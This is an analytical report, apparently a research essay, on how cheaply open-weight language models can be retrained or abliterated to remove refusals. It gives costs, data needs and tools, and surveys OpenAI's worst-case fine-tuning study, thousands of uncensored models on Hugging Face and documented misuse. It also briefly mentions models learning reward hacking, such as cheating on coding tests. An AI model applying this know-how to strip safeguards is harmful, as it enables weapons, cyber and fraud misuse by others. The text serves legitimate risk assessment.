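The division isn't clean, because learning to cheat on coding tests has sometimes changed models' dispositions as a side effect. OpenAI's team didn't test whether its security training did so. Also, a skill may not improve even when the reward suits it, and here the most checkable target improved least. Wallace and colleagues find this unsurprising, since gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on general tasks before release. OpenAI had probably already made most of the easy gains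 from checkable rewards. An attacker might gain more from a model whose developer had done less of this training.

Solutions to many public challenges are online, so a model with a browser could earn the reward by copying one. The team compiled a list of websites with solutions or source code and blocked them, along with any page that contained a flag. They saw no cheating afterwards. Checking a flag is easy, but building working targets and closing off the shortcuts both take skill.

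### How far to trust the result

OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to release, and its internal Safety Advisory Group judged that even the retrained versions fell short of High. OpenAI also brought in outside reviewers, including the evaluation organisation METR (2025), which examined the method under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise.

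The review still changed the work. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. It corrected a version of the published-protocols test that had overstated the models' performance, and added training data on finding errors in protocols. That test mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts.

METR learned less about what would count as High. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the published scores justify the verdict, though they can compare them with the scores of o3 and human experts.

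"Worst case" also overstates how extensive the training was. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small and their tools simple, and that their security data contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They didn't try adding back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. More varied data might have improved the security result, so it is weak evidence of an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. METR points out that the study's scope excluded a richer organisation, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and then published the weights.

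The comparison with other open-weight models has a different weakness, which is that the team retrained gpt-oss but not DeepSeek R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking or Moonshot's Kimi K2. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the other models, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the others came close to gpt-oss without being retrained. But the results don't show what an attacker could do with those models after the same retraining.

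### A developer's test from 2026

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published a more limited test with its two Inkling models in July 2026. The larger model has 975 billion parameters (Thinking Machines, *Inkling Model Card*, 2026), about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b. The company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested their chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber skills. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions offered no new help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

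Thinking Machines calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but the training it describes covers only the first of OpenAI's two aims, so the study doesn't show what the model could learn from someone with specialist data and a large budget. The company gives no scores for the altered versions and doesn't say whether it used reinforcement learning or SFT, so readers can't use the result to compare the methods. Outside testers, including FAR.AI for the weapons-related and cyber skills, found nothing that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models, but the company doesn't say whether they tested the altered versions.

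Both companies relied partly on a comparison with models that were already public, a baseline that changes as new models are released. If each new release is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully report a small added risk while the total keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in 2025 and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### Stronger models to start from

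The public models are now much stronger than those in OpenAI's comparison, at least in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them in 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they perform like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short security tasks. AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' full ability, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

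Moonshot's Kimi K3 went further. In July 2026, a joint team from UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had it attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The network had no active defenders and was not one of those on which gpt-oss scored zero, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Moonshot has since released the weights, as TechInformed reported.

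The best closed models have advanced further still. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. In August 2025, it was informative that a model fell short of o3, but o3 is no longer the most capable model, and an attacker today can start from better models than gpt-oss-120b.

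Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so removing its refusals would probably help a cyberattacker little. In OpenAI's study, even a skilled team gained only a few points on security challenges by retraining. An attacker may therefore gain more by waiting a few months for the next open-weight release than by retraining an old model. This argument applies less clearly to biology, because refusals held back the original gpt-oss there and AISI's cyber results don't cover it.

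But stronger models are also easier to train with a rule-checked reward, because they succeed often enough for GRPO to learn from their attempts. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, about 57 per cent of groups of eight attempts would provide a training signal. Ten attempts are too few to establish that rate, and training would be expensive because each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Still, OpenAI's disappointing result with gpt-oss is a poor guide to what the same training could add to a model that already succeeds occasionally.

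## What retraining costs in computing, data and skill

Stronger open-weight models give an attacker more to gain from retraining, but the cost depends mostly on the method, the size of the model and who does the work. Removing refusals from a small model takes less than $10 of computing with either SFT or reinforcement learning, and SFT could do it for under 50 cents in 2024. Because computing is already so cheap at that size, if checkable rewards have made retraining much easier, they must have done so by reducing the data or skill it requires.

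The table covers refusal removal on models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, because researchers have published few resource figures for anything else. "Measured" means an experiment used that amount, and "inferred" means an estimate from related work. Cells in the same row can come from different experiments. For instance, the GPU-hours for SFT come from runs with thousands of examples, not 64.

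| Method | Computing | Data | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abliteration | Less than SFT, with no training run (inferred) | Harmful and harmless prompts, no answers (measured) | Low where public code supports the model (inferred) |
| SFT | 1.00 to 1.83 GPU-hours, about $5 to $9 (measured) | 64 prompts with answers (measured) | Low (inferred) |
| RLHF or DPO | Close to SFT for DPO, many times more for RLHF (inferred) | 64 preference pairs for DPO, with weaker results (measured) | Low for DPO, high for RLHF (inferred) |
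| Model-judged reinforcement learning | 1.33 to 1.83 GPU-hours, about $7 to $9 (measured) | 1 to 64 prompts and a ready-made judge (measured) | Moderate (inferred) |
| Rule-checked reinforcement learning | Slightly less than with a judge (inferred) | Prompts and a program that can score the answers (inferred) | Moderate, plus writing a check that resists cheating (inferred) |

Every cell in the last row is an inference. Researchers have used rule-checked rewards to teach models to cheat on coding tests, but nobody seems to have published the resources needed for a harmful run of this kind. The whole skill column is also inferred, because trained researchers ran all the experiments and nobody measured how long a beginner would take.

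### Computing

In *Token Buncher*, Feng and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Nvidia H200 processors took 1.00, 1.50 and 1.83 GPU-hours for models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning took 1.33, 1.67 and 1.83. Hugging Face's *Inference Endpoints* offers a machine with eight H200s for $40 an hour, or $5 per GPU-hour. At that price, SFT would cost $5.00 to $9.15 and reinforcement learning $6.65 to $9.15. This is a managed service, so a bare rented machine would probably be cheaper.

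The two methods cost nearly the same here because Feng and colleagues deliberately matched the computing each used and didn't look for the cheapest run that would work. SFT can be much cheaper. Three earlier studies in their cost table used LoRA and needed only 0.38 to 0.43 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia processor. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, lists A100 rental at $1.30 an hour, so each run would now cost about 50 cents.

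*Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) had already reached that level. Volkov, from the safety organisation Palisade Research, removed refusals from Meta's Llama 3 with SFT on a single A100. The 8-billion-parameter version took five minutes and cost under $0.50, and the 70-billion version took 45 minutes and cost under $2.50. The smaller model could also be retrained in half an hour on a free Google Colab machine. By Volkov's account, the same job had taken hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023.

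These results date from July 2024, before *Tulu 3* gave RLVR its name. Removing refusals was therefore already affordable when RLVR arrived, and cutting the price from 50 cents to 5 would hardly change who could do it. The $0.50 excludes the cost of the examples, though. Palisade already had its own question-and-answer pairs from earlier work, in one set of about 18,000 low-quality pairs and another of about 5,000 better ones.

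Abliteration should take even less computing because it needs no training run. Volkov judged it cheaper than either training method in the same study. RLHF takes the most computing. In *Tulu 3*, PPO with a reward model used fourteen times as many machine-hours as DPO. That was ordinary training on a large dataset, so the ratio may differ for a small harmful run.

Someone could also avoid safety training by starting from a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Feng and colleagues list three projects that turned base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters into assistants, using 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour for an H100 and $1.30 for an A100, that is about $1,000 to $3,300. This is far more than the cost of a $9 run, but a determined hobbyist could still afford it.

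These figures are all for single successful runs, but a real project also pays for failed ones. Huynh mentions a published tutorial for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model that used about $25 of computing, including failed runs. Reinforcement learning probably needs more attempts than SFT because more can go wrong, but twenty runs at $9 each would still cost only $180.

### A 723-fold price gap

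Jesson found a much larger cost gap between the methods in *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, a report for the software company TensorZero. Training on the same ten examples cost $65.07 with reinforcement learning and $0.09 with SFT. The model was trained for a harmless task, finding the names of people, organisations and places in a text.

Most of that gap comes from the way OpenAI charged. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* sets a price of $100 per hour of training for reinforcement learning, while the company bills SFT and preference tuning by the number of tokens in the data. Jesson's half-hour run cost $50, plus $15.07 for another model to grade the answers. SFT cost almost nothing because the ten short examples contained very few tokens. Jesson also used different models, o4-mini for reinforcement learning and GPT-4.1 mini for SFT. When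 Feng and colleagues ran both methods on the same model and equal hardware, reinforcement learning took at most a third longer than SFT.

Neither of Jesson's models is open-weight, and the prices are becoming obsolete. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, which no longer accepts new users, according to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide.

Jesson's bills are more useful for estimating how much a trainer saves by replacing a judge model with a fixed rule. Jesson ran reinforcement learning on three tasks and recorded the grading costs separately.

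| Task | Training | Grading by a model | Grading as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | $50.00 | $15.07 | 23% |
| Working at a command line | $131.67 | $36.91 | 22% |
| Customer service | $151.67 | $50.19 | 25% |

Grading these answers with a rule that cost nothing to run would have cut the bill by about a quarter. The saving would be larger for the full training sets, where Jesson estimates that grading makes up 40 to 47 per cent of the total. These savings depend on the judge, which here was o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model that wrote out its assessments. Feng and colleagues used a small classifier that anyone can run on the same machine as the training, so replacing it with a rule would save very little computing.

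Reinforcement learning also gave uneven results despite its higher cost. It improved name extraction, but SFT on all 127 available examples did better, for $0.41. On command-line tasks, reinforcement learning helped and SFT made the model worse. In customer service, a $201.85 reinforcement learning run lowered performance. These results can't rank the methods because each was tested on different models, but they show that somebody could easily pay for several runs before one works.

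### Written answers, labels and bare prompts

Reinforcement learning can work from prompts alone, which is its most obvious saving over SFT. This saves almost no work in refusal removal, because BeaverTails, the public collection that Feng and colleagues used, includes answers along with the prompts.

If a collection contains only prompts, a model can write the answers, as in *HarmRLVR*. That study used 64 answers. At 1,000 tokens each, generating them with a 27-billion-parameter model on Tinker, a hosted training service, would cost about 36 cents at July 2026 prices, and generating 4,000 would cost about $22. Good answers that match the model's own style might take more effort.

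The harmful reinforcement learning runs also relied on labelled data, though less directly. The classifier that supplied Feng and colleagues' rewards had learned from many answers that somebody had marked as safe or unsafe. The trainer avoided paying for those labels only because the finished classifier was already public.

Preference labels are expensive only if people have to make new ones. Human comparisons have no standard public price, so a rough estimate has to come from wages. If a person earns $20 an hour and needs two minutes to compare two answers, each label costs about 67 cents and 10,000 labels cost about $6,700. An AI grader is far cheaper. Jesson paid $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for one. At those rates, a comparison with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost less than half a cent, and 10,000 comparisons would cost about $44.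 The 66,000 pairs that DeepSeek labelled for its helpfulness reward model, with four comparisons each, would cost about $1,200.

Many labels are also free. Volkov lists public collections from Anthropic, with about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 46,000 for harmlessness, and notes that BeaverTails has labels too. Reinforcement learning therefore has little advantage in data, since anyone retraining a model to comply with harmful requests can get answers, labels or prompts for free.

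The saving should be larger for a behaviour that nobody has demonstrated in public. In Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiment, the trainers could measure a juror's change of mind without any examples of unusually persuasive arguments. The same applies to long technical tasks, where correct results are easy to recognise but full worked solutions are rare.

In these cases, however, someone has to build the tasks. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* page describes how Mercor, a company that makes training environments for AI labs, used reinforcement learning on 1,240 tasks from banking, law and consulting. Besides a prompt, each task included documents to work on and marking criteria written by experts. Another customer, Mantic, trained a model to forecast world events on about 10,000 questions whose outcomes were already known. A formula could compute the reward from those outcomes, but Mantic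 still had to gather research for every question in advance. There is no comparable archive of known outcomes for training a model's dispositions.

### Libraries and hosted training

Reinforcement learning used to require clearly more skill than SFT. SFT repeats a single operation, whereas reinforcement learning usually runs one copy of the model to write answers and trains another copy on them. If the two copies diverge, training can fail without an obvious error.

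Public software libraries now handle most of this work. Huynh names Axolotl, Unsloth, torchtune and Hugging Face's TRL as common tools for fine-tuning on one's own hardware, and Feng and colleagues took some of their settings from the defaults of Verl, a public library for reinforcement learning. Such libraries probably reduce the skill needed for reinforcement learning more than for SFT, because there was more to build. But SFT is still easier, since someone using Verl has to find or write a reward and notice if the model has learned to exploit it.

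Hosted services also supply the machines. One is Tinker, which Thinking Machines launched in October 2025. Users keep the data, training program and rewards on an ordinary computer and call four functions over the internet to generate text, compute weight changes, apply them and save the result. Tinker trains only LoRA add-ons, but users can download and run them elsewhere. In research cited by Huynh, the company argues that LoRA matches full training when the dataset is not too large.

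Thinking Machines Lab opened its Tinker service to everyone in December 2025 and added Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot, according to the company's *Tinker* announcement. By October 2026, the service offered models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, according to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026). A hobbyist can now pay to do some of the work that Tse and colleagues' tiers assign to a skilled team, if the service accepts the job.

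Tinker charges per million tokens, with separate rates for text that the model reads, writes and trains on. From 17 July 2026, the rates for Qwen3-8B were $0.60 for writing and $0.44 for training. SFT incurs mostly training charges, while reinforcement learning incurs both. The July increase also raised the cost of reinforcement learning more, because it raised the price of writing by about 50 per cent and the price of training by about 10 per cent on most models. Thinking Machines announced price cuts in October, so current prices should be lower than the July prices used here.

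For a small model, renting a machine is cheaper than using Tinker. Huynh estimates that SFT on 50 million tokens costs $22 on Tinker and about $4.55 on a rented A100. Huynh was writing for Beam, which rents out such machines, and the estimate assumes that the trainer keeps the processor busy and already has working code. If it's roughly right, Tinker's users pay about $17 more to avoid managing the machine. Tinker is worth more for very large models, where users would otherwise have to coordinate many processors across several machines.

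The benefit seems greatest for reinforcement learning. Idan Shenfeld, an MIT researcher whom Thinking Machines quotes, valued being able to test ideas without building the infrastructure for training on a model's own answers. An engineer at Glean, which makes workplace search software, wrote that Tinker let the company "focus fully on data and reward design". VentureBeat quotes an early user as saying that one can "ignore compute". It also reports that a Stanford laboratory used reinforcement learning on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to raise its accuracy at converting chemical names to formulas from 15 to 50 per cent. Thinking Machines chose its testimonials for advertising, so they are little guide to the experience of customers who failed. In all of them, though, the user still has to design the reward.

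Tinker's ready-made recipes also improve SFT. One of them, MIT's self-distillation fine-tuning, uses expert demonstrations to guide a model as it learns from its own responses. On a test of using software tools, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 43 to 71 per cent, compared with 63 for ordinary SFT. The model's average on six tests of older abilities stayed at 65 per cent, whereas ordinary SFT cut it to 56. In the refusal experiments, the best argument for reinforcement learning was that it kept a model's abilities intact. On this harmless task, demonstrations achieved much the same without any reward.

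### Agents that do the training

AI agents can now write the training code as well. Techzine reported that when Thinking Machines released its first Inkling model in July 2026, the company had the model write and run its own fine-tuning job on Tinker and evaluate the result. In November its successor, Inkling 2 Small, did more of the work when it retrained Qwen3.5-4B, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. The agent wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its own mistakes. This took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426, and the retrained model's prediction error on new data was about 15 per cent lower.

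A simple SFT run on a model of this size costs a few tens of dollars at most, so a large part of the $426 presumably went on the agent's work and trial runs. For somebody who can't do the work themselves, $426 is cheap compared with hiring an engineer. But the figure comes from the developer's own demonstration, on a task the developer chose.

The PostTrainBench benchmark tests agents on training other models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) compares four models on version 1.2.

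| Agent | PostTrainBench score |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 36.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 31.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 30.5% |

These agents can clearly do some of the work, but they could still improve a lot. The comparison leaves out the strongest closed models, which may well do better. Even so, an attacker might find open models more useful. A closed model's developer can watch for harmful training jobs and cut off the user, whereas an attacker could run Kimi K3 on their own hardware after removing any refusals it has.

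It's hard to tell from these scores whether agents help reinforcement learning more than SFT, because they combine whatever methods the agent chose. An agent could write example answers for SFT or debug a reinforcement learning run. I suspect it would help more with the code for reinforcement learning, where a beginner has more to get wrong. Thinking Machines already supplies Tinker's recipes with documentation for coding agents. But if an agent writes a reward check that the model can exploit, the score will go up and the beginner may not realise that anything is wrong. This is less of a problem for removing refusals, which the user can test by asking the finished model a few questions, than for changing a broad disposition, which is harder to inspect.

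### The largest open models

Most of the largest open models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so their training cost doesn't rise in proportion to their total size. Inkling 2 Small, for instance, has 594 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion (its active parameters) for each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Lineup* says the cost of training such a model on Tinker depends on the number of active parameters.

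The next table applies Tinker's July prices to 10 million tokens, or 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. The SFT figure is a single training charge, and the reinforcement learning figure adds the charge for generating the answers. Neither includes the cost of prompts or judges.

| Model | Total parameters | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $4 | $10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | $7 | $16 |
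| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | $55 | $117 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | $37 | $79 |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 1 trillion | $48 | $103 |

On Tinker, a trillion-parameter model costs only about ten times as much to train as an 8-billion-parameter model, though it is 125 times as large. In Volkov's experiment, where both Llama models used all their parameters for every token, a model almost nine times as large took nine times as long. Tinker's prices don't exactly follow the number of active parameters either. Qwen3.5-397B, with 17 billion active parameters, costs more to train than Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 55 billion.

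Reinforcement learning costs slightly more than twice as much per token as SFT on every model in the table. The gap in total cost is probably wider for refusal removal, because SFT needs so few examples. Training on 64 answers of 1,000 tokens each, repeated ten times, uses 640,000 tokens and costs about $3 on Kimi K2.6.

Removing a trillion-parameter model's refusals by reinforcement learning would cost about $100 if it took only 10,000 sampled answers. That number is very uncertain, because the largest model from which outside researchers have removed refusals this way had 20 billion parameters, and a model that refuses more consistently would need more samples. But even 100,000 samples would cost only about $1,000.

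A trainer who doesn't use a hosted service has to fit the whole model in memory at once. Hugging Face runs a compressed version of the 975-billion-parameter Inkling on the eight-processor machine that costs $40 an hour, but training the model would take more memory and much more engineering. For most people, the main obstacle to retraining a very large model themselves is getting the software to work across many processors, which is the service Tinker sells, rather than the hourly price.

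Harmless projects show that reinforcement learning at this scale is now routine for small companies. Architect Labs trained Kimi K2.5 to write code for chip designs and raised its success rate from 48.4 to 54.5 per cent. Mercor trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on banking, law and consulting tasks. After 60 updates, the model completed 22.9 per cent of separate test tasks at the first attempt, up from 11.5 per cent.

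The cost of a run like Mercor's depends heavily on the length of each attempt. If the company drew eight attempts at each of the 1,240 tasks, it would have 9,920 in all. At Tinker's July prices, these would cost about $116 at 1,000 tokens each (roughly a one-page answer), $1,200 at 10,000 tokens and $11,600 at 100,000 tokens. Office tasks with many documents are likely to be towards the upper end. This hundredfold range in cost is far larger than the difference between the smallest and largest models.

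Better starting models offset some of this. In the company's test on investment analysis, Inkling 2 Small needed 75 updates to reach the level its predecessor reached after 200, and it finished with a higher score.

Refusal removal needs only short answers, so it stays cheap even on the largest models. Teaching a model to carry out long attacks on computer networks would cost much more. Kimi K3's attempts at the simulated company network could each use up to 100 million tokens. At Kimi K2.6's July prices for generating text and training, an attempt of that length would cost about $1,030, and a thousand would cost just over $1 million, the low end of the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed. The real cost would be lower, because much of the text an agent processes is input, for which Tinker charges its lowest rate. Using a program to check whether an attack succeeded costs almost nothing,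 but this saves little when each attempt costs hundreds of dollars.

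## Observation of modified models in circulation

Most people who use an altered model never pay for the retraining, because somebody else has already done it and published the result. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, hosts thousands of language models whose refusals the uploaders have weakened or removed. None of the studies that have counted these models lists reinforcement learning as a method. Fine-tuning was the most common method until 2025, and abliteration has since become more common.

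### How many there are

Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned "thousands" of text models to disable safeguards, but cite no count. Three other teams have counted such models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started from about 1,200 known uncensored models and followed links such as shared training data to find more. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched names and descriptions for words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated". 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, also began with keywords and had GPT-5 sort the results.

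| Study | Counted up to | Models | Compressed copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | 8,647 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | about 4,100 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,182 | 8,164 |

A compressed copy stores each of a model's numbers less precisely so the model fits on a home computer. Excluding compressed copies, each study found about 3,000 to 4,500 models. Hugging Face hosted over two million models of all kinds in September 2025, so Sokhansanj's full list made up about 0.4 per cent of them.

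All three counts depend on what uploaders chose to write. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily involve removing refusals, and 10a Labs didn't check GPT-5's sorting against human judgement. Lin and colleagues' list includes unaltered models, such as the base version of Mistral 7B, which had no refusals to remove.

Models labelled "uncensored" usually comply with more unsafe requests than unaltered models, though they still refuse some. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80 per cent of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19 per cent.

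Downloads are harder to interpret. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads for the whole list, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One person may download the same model repeatedly, for example each time a rented machine starts up, and copies shared elsewhere aren't counted. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total of about 179 million. But nearly half of those were for ten models, at least seven of which were developers' own releases, so Sokhansanj's lower total is probably the better guide to downloads of altered models.

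### Which methods made them

In mid-2025, trained or fine-tuned models outnumbered abliterated ones by 1,620 to 548, according to a count by Lin and colleagues. Another 744 came from merging, which blends the weights of an uncensored model with those of other models and needs no training. Of the 562 trained models whose descriptions named a technique, 523 used LoRA or a similar method instead of retraining the whole model.

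In November 2025, the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that abliterates a model with a single command. 10a Labs counted about 89 new altered models a month before the release and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months, not counting merges or compressed copies. Heretic produced 54 per cent of new altered models in early 2026, and the number of accounts publishing them rose from about 640 to 1,055.

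According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. NPR cites University of Nebraska at Omaha research that found abliterated models now outnumber those altered by other methods.

Heretic made removing refusals easier, and many more people then did it, but the job was already fairly easy. Lin and colleagues had already found six public abliteration scripts, and 451 models whose descriptions credited ready-made training tools. 10a Labs therefore overstates the change when it writes that removing refusals before Heretic required a working knowledge of a model's internals.

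The closest thing to reinforcement learning in these studies is DPO, which 10a Labs counts as a fine-tuning method. The studies could have missed some models made by reinforcement learning, because there is no sign of how makers altered about a fifth of 10a Labs' original models, and no technique is named for about two-thirds of Lin and colleagues' trained models. *HarmRLVR* appeared in October 2025 and *GRP-Obliteration* in February 2026, a month before 10a Labs stopped collecting data, so hobbyists had little time to copy either method.

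The biggest recent rise in the number of people altering models came from a tool that uses no reward, example answers or training run. Hobbyists also had little reason to prefer reinforcement learning, since abliteration did about as well on most of the models Russinovich and colleagues tested.

People have also abliterated some of the strongest open models, on which outside researchers have not run reinforcement learning experiments. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes altered versions of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. The uploader claims that the GLM version refuses 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. In Anthropic's September 2026 tests, GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. After Anthropic removed its restrictions, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

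### Why copying matters

Whoever alters a model pays for the alteration once, and everyone else pays only to download and run the result. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision and about 4 when heavily compressed. A LoRA add-on with one per cent as many parameters would take up about 160 megabytes, and anyone who already has the original model can attach it.

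Only a few people therefore need to know how to retrain a model for many others to use the result. 10a Labs found 1,055 accounts that had published an altered model, and 61 per cent of them had published only one. Muah.AI, a paid service for erotic role-play, reported over 14,000 active users. Lin and colleagues traced two of the models behind it to Dolphin, a family of uncensored models from a single developer. Muah.AI's users didn't need to know how to train a model, and many probably didn't know which one they were using.

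Ease of installation seems to matter more than the number of altered models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, 30 per cent of them built on Dolphin. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before Heretic, around the time Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command, became well established. The timing alone does not show that Ollama caused the rise, but the instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention it.

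Copies of a modified model also remain available after the original is removed. The account huihui-ai published 192 altered models, and other accounts made about 1,800 compressed copies of them. Lin and colleagues found a third of their listed models on at least one of five other hosting sites. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' count, so removing those accounts would affect many models at once. One of the three accounts and its 936 copies are no longer on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that other copies of those models are still in circulation.

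It is unclear how much people rely on the compressed versions. Sokhansanj attributes only 10 per cent of downloads to them, which is probably too low. By the same paper's figures, 21 per cent of all downloads came from mradermacher, the account that 10a Labs identifies as the largest publisher of compressed copies.

Copying an existing modified model helps most when many people want the same change. Lin and colleagues' keyword search of model descriptions matched 5,056 models to general uncensored content and 3,446 to sexual or other adult role-play. Someone who wants an unusual disposition, such as a hidden bias towards one company, is unlikely to find a ready-made model and would have to train one.

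### Models with deliberately different norms

A few organisations have changed a model's norms openly. The best-known political example is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American search company Perplexity retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. It had 2,167 likes on Hugging Face, the second most on Lin and colleagues' list, but wasn't among the ten most downloaded, perhaps because few people can run a model that large. Its popularity shows that politically retrained models have an audience. But the retraining was partly refusal removal on selected subjects, so R1 1776 is weak evidence that anyone has changed a model's broader dispositions.

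HitlerGPT, a hobby project on GitHub, comes closer to that. Its maker used LoRA to train a small model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. When Lin and colleagues gave it 192 prompts about Hitler and racial hatred, it answered nearly all of them, usually with hateful text. The starting model had only 410 million parameters and no refusals to overcome, and the prompts didn't test whether its behaviour had changed on other subjects. The project needed only a collection of text and ordinary fine-tuning, without a reward signal.

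Companies also sell models that refuse fewer requests. Venice.ai, an AI service, commissioned a version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from Dolphin's developer, who combined fine-tuning with abliteration, also called orthogonalization. Venice.ai reports that the model refuses 2.2 per cent of requests. Other accounts made 73 copies of it.

商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes a start-up called Abliteration that edited GLM-5.3 in the same way. The company markets the result for offensive security work, but says its models still refuse to write sexual content about children or text about self-harm, a shorter list of refusals than Z.AI's. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without oversight.

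### Documented misuse

The clearest evidence of harm concerns image generators. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This shows that people alter open models for serious crimes, but we can infer little from it about reinforcement learning or language models, because image generators are usually much smaller and people alter them in different ways.

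For language models, the evidence mostly shows interest or intent. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models. Most advertised services, and the rest explained how to build one at home. One of the services was WormGPT, a tool for cybercriminals. Its seller claimed it ran on GPT-J, which had never had safety training, so the seller wouldn't have needed to remove any refusals.

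NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Nobody has shown that the model gave correct information or that the person tried to act on it. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted AI help with scam calls. This is evidence of demand for the tool, but not of a completed fraud.

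Estimates of how many applications have a harmful purpose differ. 10a Labs classed 25 per cent of its 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking and fraud. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 similar projects. The reviewers judged 14 (6 per cent) malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. Different definitions may explain much of the gap. The 1,643 projects averaged only about seven stars each (GitHub's measure of approval), so many probably have few users.

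None of this shows how often people use these models to commit crimes. People can run them offline, where neither the developer nor anyone else sees the requests, so the small number of documented cases doesn't show that misuse is rare.

Altered models may also encourage people to do harm. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful enthusiasm. Most likely, the model has kept the friendly manner its developer gave it and lost only the refusal, so the enthusiasm would be a side effect of abliteration rather than a new hostile disposition. The enthusiasm could still be dangerous for an isolated person who is already considering violence.

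### What open weights make possible

Much of the research on how easily models can be modified depends on the same access to weights that attackers use. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best available. With a closed model, they would have needed the developer's permission to examine or change the weights.

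FAR.AI used this access in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, removing refusals from Llama 3 models of different sizes and measuring how many dangerous biology questions each model could and would answer. The gap between versions with and without refusals grew with model size, so refusals prevented more dangerous answers in larger models. Golechha and colleagues, who work outside Anthropic, could also test its finding about reward hacking only because they had open models to train.

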